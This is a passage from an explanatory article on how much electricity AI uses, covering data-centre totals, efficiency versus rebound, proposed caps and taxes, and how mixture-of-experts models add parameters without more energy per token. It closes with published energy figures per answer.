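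The plateau also ended before the boom in chatbots. US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, and use began rising around 2017, some five years before ChatGPT came out. By 2023 it had reached 176 TWh, Mytton reports. The 2020 study had not assumed that the trend would continue by itself. Its researchers urged governments to extend it with stricter energy standards, financial incentives and research into more efficient computing and cooling, according to Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020).

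### How much electricity AI uses

*Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2024 at about 415 TWh. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025, an increase of 17%. These totals cover all data centre work, including email, video and banking. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of the 2025 total, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which takes its figures from the IEA.

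| Electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, IEA projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 415 | 485 | about 950 |
| AI-focused data centres | about 103 | 155 | 465 |
| Other data centres | about 312 | 330 | 480 |
| Google's data centres, all services | 30.8 | about 42.6 | – |

The 2024 split is based on the IEA's statement that electricity use by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025. If that is right, these centres accounted for about three quarters of the year's growth. Only the second row comes close to measuring AI alone, and it is inexact because AI models also run in ordinary data centres. S&P Global's estimate of the total for 2025 is higher, at 788 TWh, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh.

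Total energy use can grow even at a very efficient company such as Google. Its data centres used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. Their use rose by another 11.8 TWh in 2025, New Project Media reports in *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, so it nearly tripled in five years. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* puts the overhead energy of its data centres at 83% below the industry average, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that they were still becoming more efficient. These figures cover search, YouTube and cloud services as well as AI, so they don't show how much of the growth is due to AI.

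The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that applied to all the work in AI-focused data centres, a 50% rise in electricity use would mean that they did about 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024. Major providers reported three times as many active users, which would leave a fivefold increase in work per user. This calculation is rough, because the electricity also covers training and the tenfold fall applies to tasks of a fixed kind. Simple questions can't explain much of the growth, because AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year even if they replaced every ordinary internet search. Video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

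Some of the extra use is rebound, since few people would run agents at the prices of a few years ago, but some would have happened anyway as more people heard about AI. The totals don't separate the two. The difference matters for forecasts because growth from new users ends when everyone who wants AI has it, while rebound can continue as long as efficiency improves.

### What constant energy would have required of ChatGPT

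According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, a 20-fold increase. Measured from the 100 million that OpenAI announced in November 2023, the increase would be tenfold. If the increase by September 2026 was twelvefold, between these two estimates, energy per user would have had to fall by 92% to hold total energy constant.

A twelvefold fall in energy per request over about three years means a 2.3-fold fall each year. Chips that improve 1.3-fold a year would provide a factor of 2.2 over that period. Better software, smaller models or shorter answers would have to provide the remaining factor of 5.5. If the average user also made twice as many requests, energy per request would have to fall 24-fold.

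At the IEA's rate of improvement, tenfold a year, the energy needed for a fixed task would fall 1,000-fold in three years. Total energy use can still rise as tasks become more demanding. If one request in 500 is replaced by one that takes 500 times the energy, the average energy per request roughly doubles.

### A scenario model of efficiency and demand

Kim and colleagues tried to work out when efficiency wins and when demand does. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, an established simulation of energy, the economy and climate, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. The central equation is

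**E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)**

where E is electricity use, S is the amount of computation that the economy demands, in FLOPs, and γ is the energy per FLOP, including cooling and other overheads. The simulation calculates S from economic growth and prices. In simplified form, S is proportional to income^a × price^b. The income elasticity a is 2.5 in the baseline, so a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computation by about 2.5%. The price elasticity b is −0.7.

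| Scenario | Assumption | AI electricity use in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Energy per FLOP stays constant | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Rapid | Efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | Falls to levels that the researchers call implausibly low |
| Slow | Efficiency rises by about 180% per decade | Below the baseline, but by less than in the rapid case |
| Different price response | Price elasticity of −0.2 or −1.2 | Within 5% of the baseline |
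| Stronger income response | Income elasticity of 3.5 | About 150% above the baseline by mid-century |

When efficiency improves rapidly, demand grows faster than efficiency only if the income elasticity is very high, but when efficiency improves slowly, a more moderate elasticity is enough. How long the gains last also matters, because the point at which demand overtakes efficiency can differ by decades between a fast improvement that stops in 2035 and a slower one that continues.

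Holding energy use constant is probably harder in reality than in the model. In the baseline, energy per FLOP never changes, so computation grows as fast as electricity use. Both only double between 2030 and 2050, which is about 3.5% a year. By contrast, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, despite large gains in efficiency. Demand grows slowly in the model because it follows income. With an income elasticity of 2.5, income growth of 1.4% a year produces the 3.5%. The model barely accounts for a new technology that spreads much faster than incomes rise.

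The elasticities, too, come from studies of internet services, digital sectors and Bitcoin rather than from data on AI. With a price elasticity of −0.7, rebound can't exceed 100%, so the baseline rules out by assumption the possibility that worries Wiesner and colleagues. The starting level may also be too high. The 420 TWh for American AI in 2030 is about what the IEA projects for all US data centres, and nearly as much as the 465 TWh it projects for AI-focused centres worldwide.

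The IEA's scenarios suggest that slower growth in demand would limit data centres' electricity use more than higher efficiency would. In the High Efficiency Case, which assumes faster progress in hardware, software and buildings, data centres still use about 970 TWh in 2035, twice the 2025 figure. Electricity use levels off only in the Headwinds Case, at around 700 TWh, because companies adopt AI more slowly than expected and efficiency gains offset most of the remaining growth. If adoption is faster than expected, the total exceeds 1,700 TWh.

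### Caps and taxes

Governments could hold energy use constant if neither efficiency nor saturation does. Wiesner and colleagues propose limits on the electricity available to data centres for AI, or compute budgets for institutions and individuals. Under a cap, rebound can't raise the total, and any efficiency gain goes into more or better answers. If governments had capped AI-focused data centres at the 155 TWh they used in 2025, a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chips' energy efficiency would allow 3.7 times as many operations in 2030, not counting any progress in algorithms.

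A cap would be hard to enforce. A limit in one country gives companies a reason to build in another, and governments that see AI as a matter of national power may refuse to join. Wiesner and colleagues themselves warn that countries may put an advantage in computing ahead of sustainability. Regulators would also need much better data than companies now publish to separate AI from other computing in the same buildings. And a cap might prevent uses of AI that save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that proven applications could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. But Ostrovsky expects many of these savings to come from older kinds of machine learning, not from large language models, so a cap need not affect them much.

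The other proposal is a tax that makes companies pay for the environmental harm of the energy they use. Companies could still choose which uses are worth the cost, but a tax doesn't limit total energy use, so the government would have to keep raising it as demand grew. The tax would also have to be high. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of an answer, and the price elasticity of use is −0.7. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of an answer by 10% and reduce use by about 6%. To halve use, the price of electricity would have to rise about 18-fold. This calculation doesn't account for the more efficient chips that a tax would encourage companies to buy.

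Kim and colleagues also conclude that price-based policies have limited effect, because changing the price elasticity hardly affected their results. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because none of their scenarios includes a large tax, and the elasticity can't make much difference in a simulation where the price of AI barely changes.

Wiesner and colleagues also suggest training models with a penalty for energy use, and reserving heavy reasoning for valuable purposes such as cancer research while restricting it for holiday planning or advertising. Training models to use less energy would by itself be another efficiency gain, subject to the same rebound. To restrict heavy reasoning by purpose, someone would have to decide which questions deserve it, and providers would have to inspect each request because the same model handles them all.

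### Whether electricity will run short before 2030

Shortages of power and chips could also hold energy use down. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and long waits for grid connections and permits. The agency also expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. These bottlenecks make the highest forecasts for the next few years less likely, but the IEA still projects that data-centre electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple.

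Ostrovsky thinks that American power supply will probably keep up. Companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity, and they can build their own gas plants if the grid connection takes too long. Data centres could also use the grid's spare capacity. If they partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

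The IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, a data centre powered only by on-site gas needs generating capacity 30 to 70% above its demand. Turbines are also scarce. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects the IEA tracks in the United States have started clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Forecasts differ widely on how much power AI will need. According to Ostrovsky, US AI data centres could require 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Drawing that much power constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, almost twice what the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres worldwide. Growth that fast would be much more likely to run into the bottlenecks the IEA describes.

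Local limits may matter sooner than national ones. Data centres already use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. A data centre that can't get a larger grid connection has to work with constant power, so it can do more only by becoming more efficient. But its owner can build the next one elsewhere, and the IEA thinks investment in new equipment and factories could push demand above its central projection after 2030.

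## Whether parameter counts can grow without more energy

A data centre with a fixed power supply can move to a larger model and still serve as many people only if the larger model uses no more energy per answer. Desislavov and colleagues thought part of the improvement in performance at constant energy could come from a fast increase in the number of parameters. Adding parameters without using more energy is hard in a dense network, the ordinary kind, which uses every parameter to process every token. Each token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so on the same chips a dense model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the energy per token.

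More efficient chips loosen this limit slowly. If they do 1.3 times as many operations per joule each year, a dense model can grow 1.3-fold a year at constant energy per token, or about 14-fold in ten years. Language models grew much faster than that before 2021. FLOPs per token rose more than 3,000-fold in the three years between the original Transformer and GPT-3, while chips improving at this rate would have become 2.2 times as efficient. To grow that fast at constant energy per token, a network would have to store parameters without using them all for every token.

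### Parameters and energy in image networks

In the 2021 data, the correlation between parameters and FLOPs is 0.994 for Transformers and 0.772 for convolutional networks, the main type of image network at the time. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A convolutional network applies the same small set of parameters at every position in the image, so the number of operations depends on the size of the image as well as on the parameters. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of operations without adding parameters.

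Desislavov and colleagues multiplied depth, width² and resolution² to estimate the FLOPs of EfficientNet-L2, but elsewhere they print the relationship as a sum, d + w² + r², and cite the researchers who designed the EfficientNet family. The sum is probably a misprint. In *EfficientNet* (2019), the designers started with a network of 0.4 billion operations and separately quadrupled its depth, doubled its width and doubled its resolution. Each change raised the count to 1.8 or 1.9 billion, which is much closer to the fourfold increase predicted by a product than to the twofold increase predicted by a sum. *Google is all you need* (2025), which uses the network, also gives a product.

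The same experiments show that extra compute can help without extra parameters. Doubling the resolution raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1%, about as much as quadrupling the depth did.

The 2021 paper's best evidence for progress at constant energy is its series of networks with roughly the same compute as AlexNet. Its appendix also lists their parameters:

| Model | Year | Parameters | GFLOPs per image | FLOPs per parameter |
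|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 61.0 million | 1.42 | 23 |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 62.4 million | 2.34 | 38 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.8 million | 3.00 | 441 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 4.2 million | 1.14 | 271 |
| MobileNetV2 1.4 | 2018 | 6.9 million | 1.18 | 171 |

Accuracy rose by 18 points from the first row to the last, while the number of parameters fell by almost 90%. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its final layers, which use each parameter only once per image. Later designers removed most of those layers and used the operations for convolutions instead. The series therefore supports the claim that better methods can raise performance at constant energy, but not the claim about a fast increase in parameters. The 2021 paper has no series in which parameters grew quickly while FLOPs stayed the same.

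Measured energy follows parameter count less closely than it follows the number of operations (FLOPs). For the image models that Yang and colleagues ran on an A100, the correlation with energy per image was 0.66 for parameters, 0.87 for FLOPs and 0.90 for activations, the network's intermediate results, which the chip often has to write to memory and read back. A straight-line fit accounts for 43% of the variation in energy using parameters, 75% using FLOPs and 81% using activations.

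Henderson and colleagues found no strong correlation between energy use and either parameter count or FLOPs. But Yang and colleagues point out that those tests processed one image at a time, which makes large networks look more energy-efficient than they are in normal use.

A correlation of 0.66 between parameter count and energy use is loose enough that a design could have many parameters and use only modest energy. But that figure comes from image networks of many types. In dense language models, energy use follows parameter count much more closely, because nearly all the parameters are used in the same number of calculations for each token.

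### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts lets a language model gain parameters without a matching increase in FLOPs. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main steps. The attention step relates a token to the ones before it. The feed-forward step, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts.

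When a token reaches such a layer, a small component called the router calculates a score for every expert. The layer sends the token only to the few experts with the highest scores, then adds their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token.

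A recent example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gives 49 billion active parameters for the October 2026 preview version. The model has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus a shared one, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

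If the 128 experts are all the same size and each token uses 1/32 of them, these figures imply that the experts hold about 1,030 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Every token also uses the remaining 20 billion or so parameters, which are in the attention steps, the shared expert and other common parts.

Mistral Large 4 needs about 104 billion FLOPs per token, at 2 FLOPs for each of its 52 billion active parameters. A dense model with 52 billion parameters would need the same, while a dense model with Mistral Large 4's full 1.05 trillion would need 2,100 billion, about 20 times as much. Counting only operations, Mistral Large 4 has about 20 times as many parameters as the smaller dense model but uses no more energy per token.

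Some smaller models also activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and activates 6 billion, The Decoder reports. The largest of Mistral's small dense models from December 2025 has 14 billion parameters, all of them active. Mistral Small 4 therefore has more than eight times as many parameters but needs less than half the FLOPs per token.

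The large models also show how parameter counts can grow between generations. Mistral Large 3 had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). In less than a year, the total grew by 56% and the active number by 27%. If chips became 1.3 times as energy-efficient over the same year, the energy for the operations in one token stayed about constant despite this growth. This is the kind of growth the 2021 claim requires, though it is far smaller than the 3,000-fold increase that led to GPT-3.

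### What FLOPs leave out

The unused experts still take up memory, because the router may choose any of them for the next token. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model takes up about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and that Mistral specifies four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs to run it. A dense model with 52 billion parameters would take up about 26 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on a single GPU.

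Chips also use energy to fetch parameters from memory, and the amount per token depends on how many tokens they process together. When a dense model serves a batch of 100 users, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all 100 tokens. In a mixture of experts, those tokens go to different experts. Each expert in Mistral Large 4 gets on average only 1/32 of the batch, so the chip uses each expert parameter it reads for far fewer tokens.

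The table compares Mistral Large 4 with two dense models, one with as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 uses for each token and one with as many as Mistral Large 4 stores. The figures assume that the router chooses experts at random, though real routers don't choose exactly at random.

| | Dense, 52 billion parameters | Mistral Large 4 | Dense, 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token | 104 billion | 104 billion | 2,100 billion |
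| Memory for the parameters at 4 bits each | 26 GB | 525 GB | 525 GB |
| Parameters read per token, batch of 1 | 52 billion | 52 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Parameters read per token, batch of 16 | 3.3 billion | 27 billion | 66 billion |
| Parameters read per token, batch of 128 | 0.4 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Parameters read per token, batch of 1,024 | 0.05 billion | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |

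For a single user, the chips read no more parameters with the sparse model than with the smaller dense one. In a batch of 128, nearly every expert is used by at least one token, so the chips read almost the whole model at every step, as they would with a dense model of the same total size. At that batch size, they read about 20 times as many parameters per token with Mistral Large 4 as with the smaller dense model.

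In very large batches this matters less, because the reading for each token becomes small compared with the arithmetic, which is the same for both. A company with millions of users can fill such batches, but a hospital or university running its own copy of the model may not be able to, and would then get less of the saving estimated from FLOPs.

Communication between chips also takes energy. When the experts are spread over several GPUs, the numbers that represent a token must travel to the chosen expert's GPU and back in every layer. If many tokens choose the same expert, its GPU has a backlog while other GPUs sit idle. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, describes software that spreads the experts over many GPUs and balances the load between them, using the fast links in its GB200 NVL72 system.

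NVIDIA reports that this system produces over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, or at most 0.2 joules per token. *Position* gives about 1.2 joules per token for a dense model of about 65 billion parameters at 4 bits. Mistral Large 3, which is sparse, has ten times the parameters and uses a sixth of the energy per token. Only a factor of 1.6 comes from its smaller number of active parameters, and the remaining factor of nearly 4 must come from newer chips, better software and different test conditions. The lower figure is also NVIDIA's result for its own product. Still, it suggests that reading memory and moving data need not cancel the savings from a sparse design when the hardware suits it and the batches are large.

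The GPUs that hold the experts draw power even when idle, and a sparse model needs more of them. According to news.at, the examples on Mistral's page for the model run it on eight GPUs. If a model has so few users that its GPUs are busy for only a few minutes an hour, they may use most of their energy while idle, however few operations each token takes.

### How much the inactive parameters help

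Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether extra parameters improve a model's answers. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, they trained mixtures of experts with different sizes and levels of sparsity, which they define as the share of experts that a token doesn't use. Mistral Large 4's sparsity would be 97%. For each training budget, they fitted a surface that gives the loss for any combination of size and sparsity.

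With a fixed amount of training compute, sparser models reached a lower loss, meaning they made better predictions. As sparsity rose, the best total number of parameters increased and the best number of active parameters fell, so the best models used fewer FLOPs per token and needed less compute to run. The pattern held at every training budget tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same trends in its own training runs at five budgets.

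Abnar and colleagues extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to include sparsity:

**L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e**

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the sparsity, so 1−S is roughly the share of parameters in use. The terms with a, b and e come from the older law. In the fitted formula λ is negative, so the term with c shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The term with d lets the effect of sparsity depend on the size of the model. If δ and γ are equal, this term depends only on the number of active parameters. To test the formula, the researchers left out all models with 98% sparsity and predicted their loss from the rest.

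If memory limits the total number of parameters, greater sparsity helps only up to a point. A sparser model then uses fewer parameters to process each token, and eventually the loss gets worse. The best sparsity is higher for larger models. The paper is inconsistent about how the best sparsity changes with the training budget, since one passage describes a fall and the summary describes a rise. A fall makes more sense, because a company with more compute and a fixed number of parameters can use more of them for each token.

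Other studies agree that sparsity helps but measure it differently:

- *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compares the compute that sparse and dense models need, using over 300 trained models. The advantage follows a power law in both the share of active parameters and the training budget. To test the law, the researchers trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, and it had an advantage of more than 7 times over its dense equivalent, as predicted.
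- *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, is based on 446 experiments. It finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows.
- *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses over 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. It concludes that a mixture of experts can make better use of memory than a dense model.

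A mixture of experts can outperform a dense model of the same total size, and so make better use of memory, even though it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It needs fewer FLOPs per token, so it can learn from more text with the same training compute.

These results come from much smaller models than the ones companies now sell. Abnar and colleagues illustrate their main findings at 10²⁰ FLOPs, a hundred-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁵. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the benefit lasts at larger scales. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the advantage of sparse models shrank as the models grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues attributed this to training every model on the same amount of text and keeping the experts the same size. When they varied both, sparse models were better at every budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*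 (2026), a theoretical paper, gives conditions under which extra experts mainly lower the scaling curve by a constant factor without making it steeper. Under those conditions, a company that switches to a mixture of experts gets a one-time gain but doesn't progress faster afterward.

### Tasks that need more operations

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee equal improvement on every task. Abnar and colleagues compared models that had the same loss but different sparsity. The models scored about the same on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension.

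The researchers suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks, but they haven't confirmed it. They cite a study by Jelassi and colleagues that is consistent with this explanation. In that study, adding experts kept improving performance on memorisation, but performance on reasoning levelled off below that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

One remedy is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which adds operations without adding parameters. In tests by Abnar and colleagues, this helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. But the extra tokens offset some of the energy saved by sparsity. If a sparse model uses a fifth of the energy per token that a dense model does, but needs five times as many tokens for an equally good answer, the two use the same energy per answer. For tasks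 that depend on knowledge, extra parameters come closer to improving performance without using more energy.

### Parameters against training text

Keeping training energy constant imposes a separate limit, because a company that doubles a model's active parameters must then halve the text it trains the model on.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best number of parameters for a dense model grows roughly as the square root of training compute. If chips become 1.3 times as energy-efficient each year and the energy for a training run stays constant, that number grows by about 14% a year, or 3.7-fold in ten years. Holding energy per token constant would allow 14-fold growth over the same period. A company could train a dense model larger than the best size with the same energy, but it would have to use less text, and the model would probably perform worse.

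In a mixture of experts, the inactive parameters don't add to the training compute, so a company can add experts without reducing the amount of training text. But each expert then learns from less of that text. If each token uses 4 of 128 experts, a training run on 10 trillion tokens gives each expert about 310 billion. With 256 experts, each would get half as many. Abnar and colleagues found that each level of sparsity has a best total size, and that models beyond it are under-trained. The total number of parameters can therefore grow faster than the number of active ones, but with a fixed training budget it can't grow indefinitely.

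A company that expects to serve billions of requests may train a model with fewer active parameters on more text than is optimal under the scaling law. Training then takes more energy to reach the same loss, but each answer takes less.

### The same ability in fewer parameters

Parameter growth may be less important than the 2021 conclusion suggests, because newer models do more with each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University, measures this with capability density, which is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well as the tested model, divided by the number the tested model has. If a model with 5 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 20 billion, its density is 4.

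*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) measured the density of 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. If that trend continued, a dense model with 8 billion parameters could match one with 100 billion from a year earlier, using about a twelfth of the FLOPs per token. A company could also keep its model the same size and improve its performance without using more energy per token.

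The rate is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure the absolute ability of a language model, so they use relative density and common benchmarks. Performance also rises slowly with size, so a small increase in score implies a large increase in density. As with the estimates of algorithmic progress, part of the gain may come from tuning for benchmarks and distillation from larger models.

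The law also appears to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall facts. It fitted accuracy to the number of parameters and the release date:

**accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months**

A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, the rate the study uses for reasoning benchmarks, models of a fixed size should also have gained about 15 points a year. The measured gain was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study attributes newer models' better reasoning for their size to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures, not to more compact storage of facts.

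Whether a better model needs more parameters depends on what it has to do better. Models of a fixed size have improved quickly at reasoning, so a company with a constant energy supply can benefit without making its models larger. But a model still seems to need more parameters to recall more facts without looking them up. A mixture of experts can hold the extra parameters without using more FLOPs per token, but the company still has to supply and power the memory for them.

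## What an answer costs in energy

In the 2021 data on image recognition, the energy needed for a given accuracy fell over time, while the energy used by the most accurate models rose. It is harder to check whether language models follow the same pattern, because the energy of an answer depends on the energy per token and the number of tokens. Better chips, software and network designs reduce the energy per token, but the number of tokens has grown since developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Processing the question also takes energy, but much less per token, because the chip processes all its tokens together.

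### Correct answers per joule

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, measured the accuracy and energy use of more than 20 models on over a million questions. Most of the models were small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. About half the questions were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems with known answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, another language model compared each reply with that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Software read the AI chip's power use 20 times a second but did not count the rest of the computer.

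For each year, the comparison pairs the best small model with a chip that an individual could own. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Success rate per watt, relative to 2023 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
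| Power drawn by the chip | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 in the 5.3-fold gain to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The 3.1 is the ratio of the two success rates, 71.3% and 23.2%. The success rate can't keep rising at that pace, because a perfect score would be only 1.4 times GPT-OSS-120B's. The 1.7 is the factor by which power fell, and it reflects more than two years of progress in chips. Nvidia's data sheet for the card used for 2023 dates from 2019, and that card's successor, used for 2024, was on the market by early 2023.

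Success per watt also doesn't measure energy. If one chip draws half as much power as another but takes twice as long to solve the same tasks, it uses the same energy and scores twice as high. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the M4 Max running MiniMax-M2.5 scored 3.7 times as high per watt as a server with eight H100s running the same model. But the M4 Max used 6.6 kilojoules per task, while the server used 2.3.

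Success per joule is the better measure for a fixed supply of electricity. Its inverse is the energy per correct answer, which includes the energy used on wrong ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an 18-fold improvement in success per joule, a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. If the 3.1 is again the ratio of success rates, the energy per question fell 5.9-fold while the share of successful answers tripled. The 5.9 would then include anything that reduced the energy per question, such as fewer active parameters, as well as better chips.

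The paper is unclear about how long this took. The main text presents the gain alongside the two-year comparison, but the chart's caption gives 16 months. Energy per question fell about 2.4-fold a year if it took two years, or 3.8-fold a year if it took 16 months. Either rate supports the claim that performance can rise at constant energy, since these models improved while using less energy.

The gains were smallest on the hardest problems. According to the paper's text, the success rate on the most difficult reasoning questions rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. A chart caption gives the final figure as 51%, but this group still comes last. Small models can therefore produce answers that once needed large ones, using less energy, but they don't match the best models.

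### One question at a time

Most of these tests ran one question at a time, as a personal computer would. Data centres process many questions together, which lowers the energy per answer more than several years of progress do. On a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, the model Qwen3-8B used 6,449 joules per question when the chip handled one question at a time and 548 joules when it handled 64 at once.

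The chip drew 883 watts with the larger batch and 255 watts with a single question. These figures imply that it took about 40 seconds to answer all 64 questions and about 25 seconds to answer one. It did 64 times the work in 1.6 times the time, at 3.5 times the power, because it could use each parameter it fetched from memory for many questions.

The saving also differs between models. Running 64 questions in a batch improved success per joule 11- to 12-fold for two dense models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and almost 20-fold for GPT-OSS-120B, a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Batching moved GPT-OSS-120B from last of the three to first, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that it leaves the ranking of models stable. Tests with one question at a time may therefore understate how much data centres have gained from sparse models.

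### What companies report

Google published the most complete measurement of the energy used by a deployed AI product. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model behind the Gemini assistant, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and recorded how much power the machines running them drew. They estimate that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the networks that connect those devices to Google.

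*The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* (Mytton) attributes 58% of the total to AI chips, 24% to processors and memory, and 18% to idle machines and overhead. *How much energy does Google's AI use* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) gives a figure of only 0.10 watt-hours for active AI chips alone. But 58% of the 0.24 watt-hour total is 0.14 watt-hours, so the lower figure probably also assumes that the chips are busier than they are in practice.

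Researchers at Microsoft estimated the energy of large models in general. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated 10,000 queries for each of several open models, using Nvidia's published figures for how many tokens a server produces per second. The energy of a query is

**server power × tokens written ÷ tokens per second × data-centre overhead**

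For models with over 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 watt-hours, and half of all queries used between 0.16 and 0.60. A rough calculation of the median starts with a server with eight H100s, which draws about 7,100 watts, 70% of its maximum. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users, each token takes 3.1 joules. A 300-token answer then takes about 930 joules, and an overhead factor of 1.2 raises that to 1,110 joules, or 0.31 watt-hours.

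The Microsoft figure covers the whole server but not idle machines, the network between servers or spare capacity. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for these when they estimate the energy use of a large service. They also compare their results with ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that measures the energy use of open models under realistic loads, though mostly for the GPUs alone.

| Answer | Who produced the figure | What it includes | Energy |
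|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | Google, from measurements of its own machines | Servers, idle machines, overhead | 0.24 Wh |
| Median query to a model with over 200 billion parameters | Microsoft, simulated | Servers, overhead | 0.31 Wh |
| "Average" ChatGPT query | Sam Altman of OpenAI, method unpublished | Unknown | 0.34 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 367 tokens written | ML.ENERGY, measured | Mainly GPUs | 0.21 Wh |
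| Median query with long reasoning, 5,000 tokens written | Microsoft, simulated | Servers, overhead | 3.91 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 on B200s, 11,287 tokens written | ML.ENERGY, measured | Mainly GPUs | 7.45 Wh |

The figures for short answers agree fairly well, considering how differently their sources obtained them. Most of the much higher estimates come from tests without batching. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, on H100s with 16-bit numbers. It used 1.72 watt-hours per query when it ran one question at a time, and 0.04 with realistic batches. Figures from different years can therefore be compared only if they were measured under similar conditions.

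Companies still publish little about their most capable models. *How much energy does AI really use* (Peters, 2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5, which would be over 160 times Google's median. The estimate doesn't rest on OpenAI's own data, so it could be far off.

### Google's 33-fold reduction

Elsworth and colleagues also claim that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Vahdat and Dean say that the year ran from May 2024 to May 2025 and that no independent party has checked the figure. They also say that the answers improved over the same period. If so, this is the clearest case of a widely used language model getting better while using less energy per answer.

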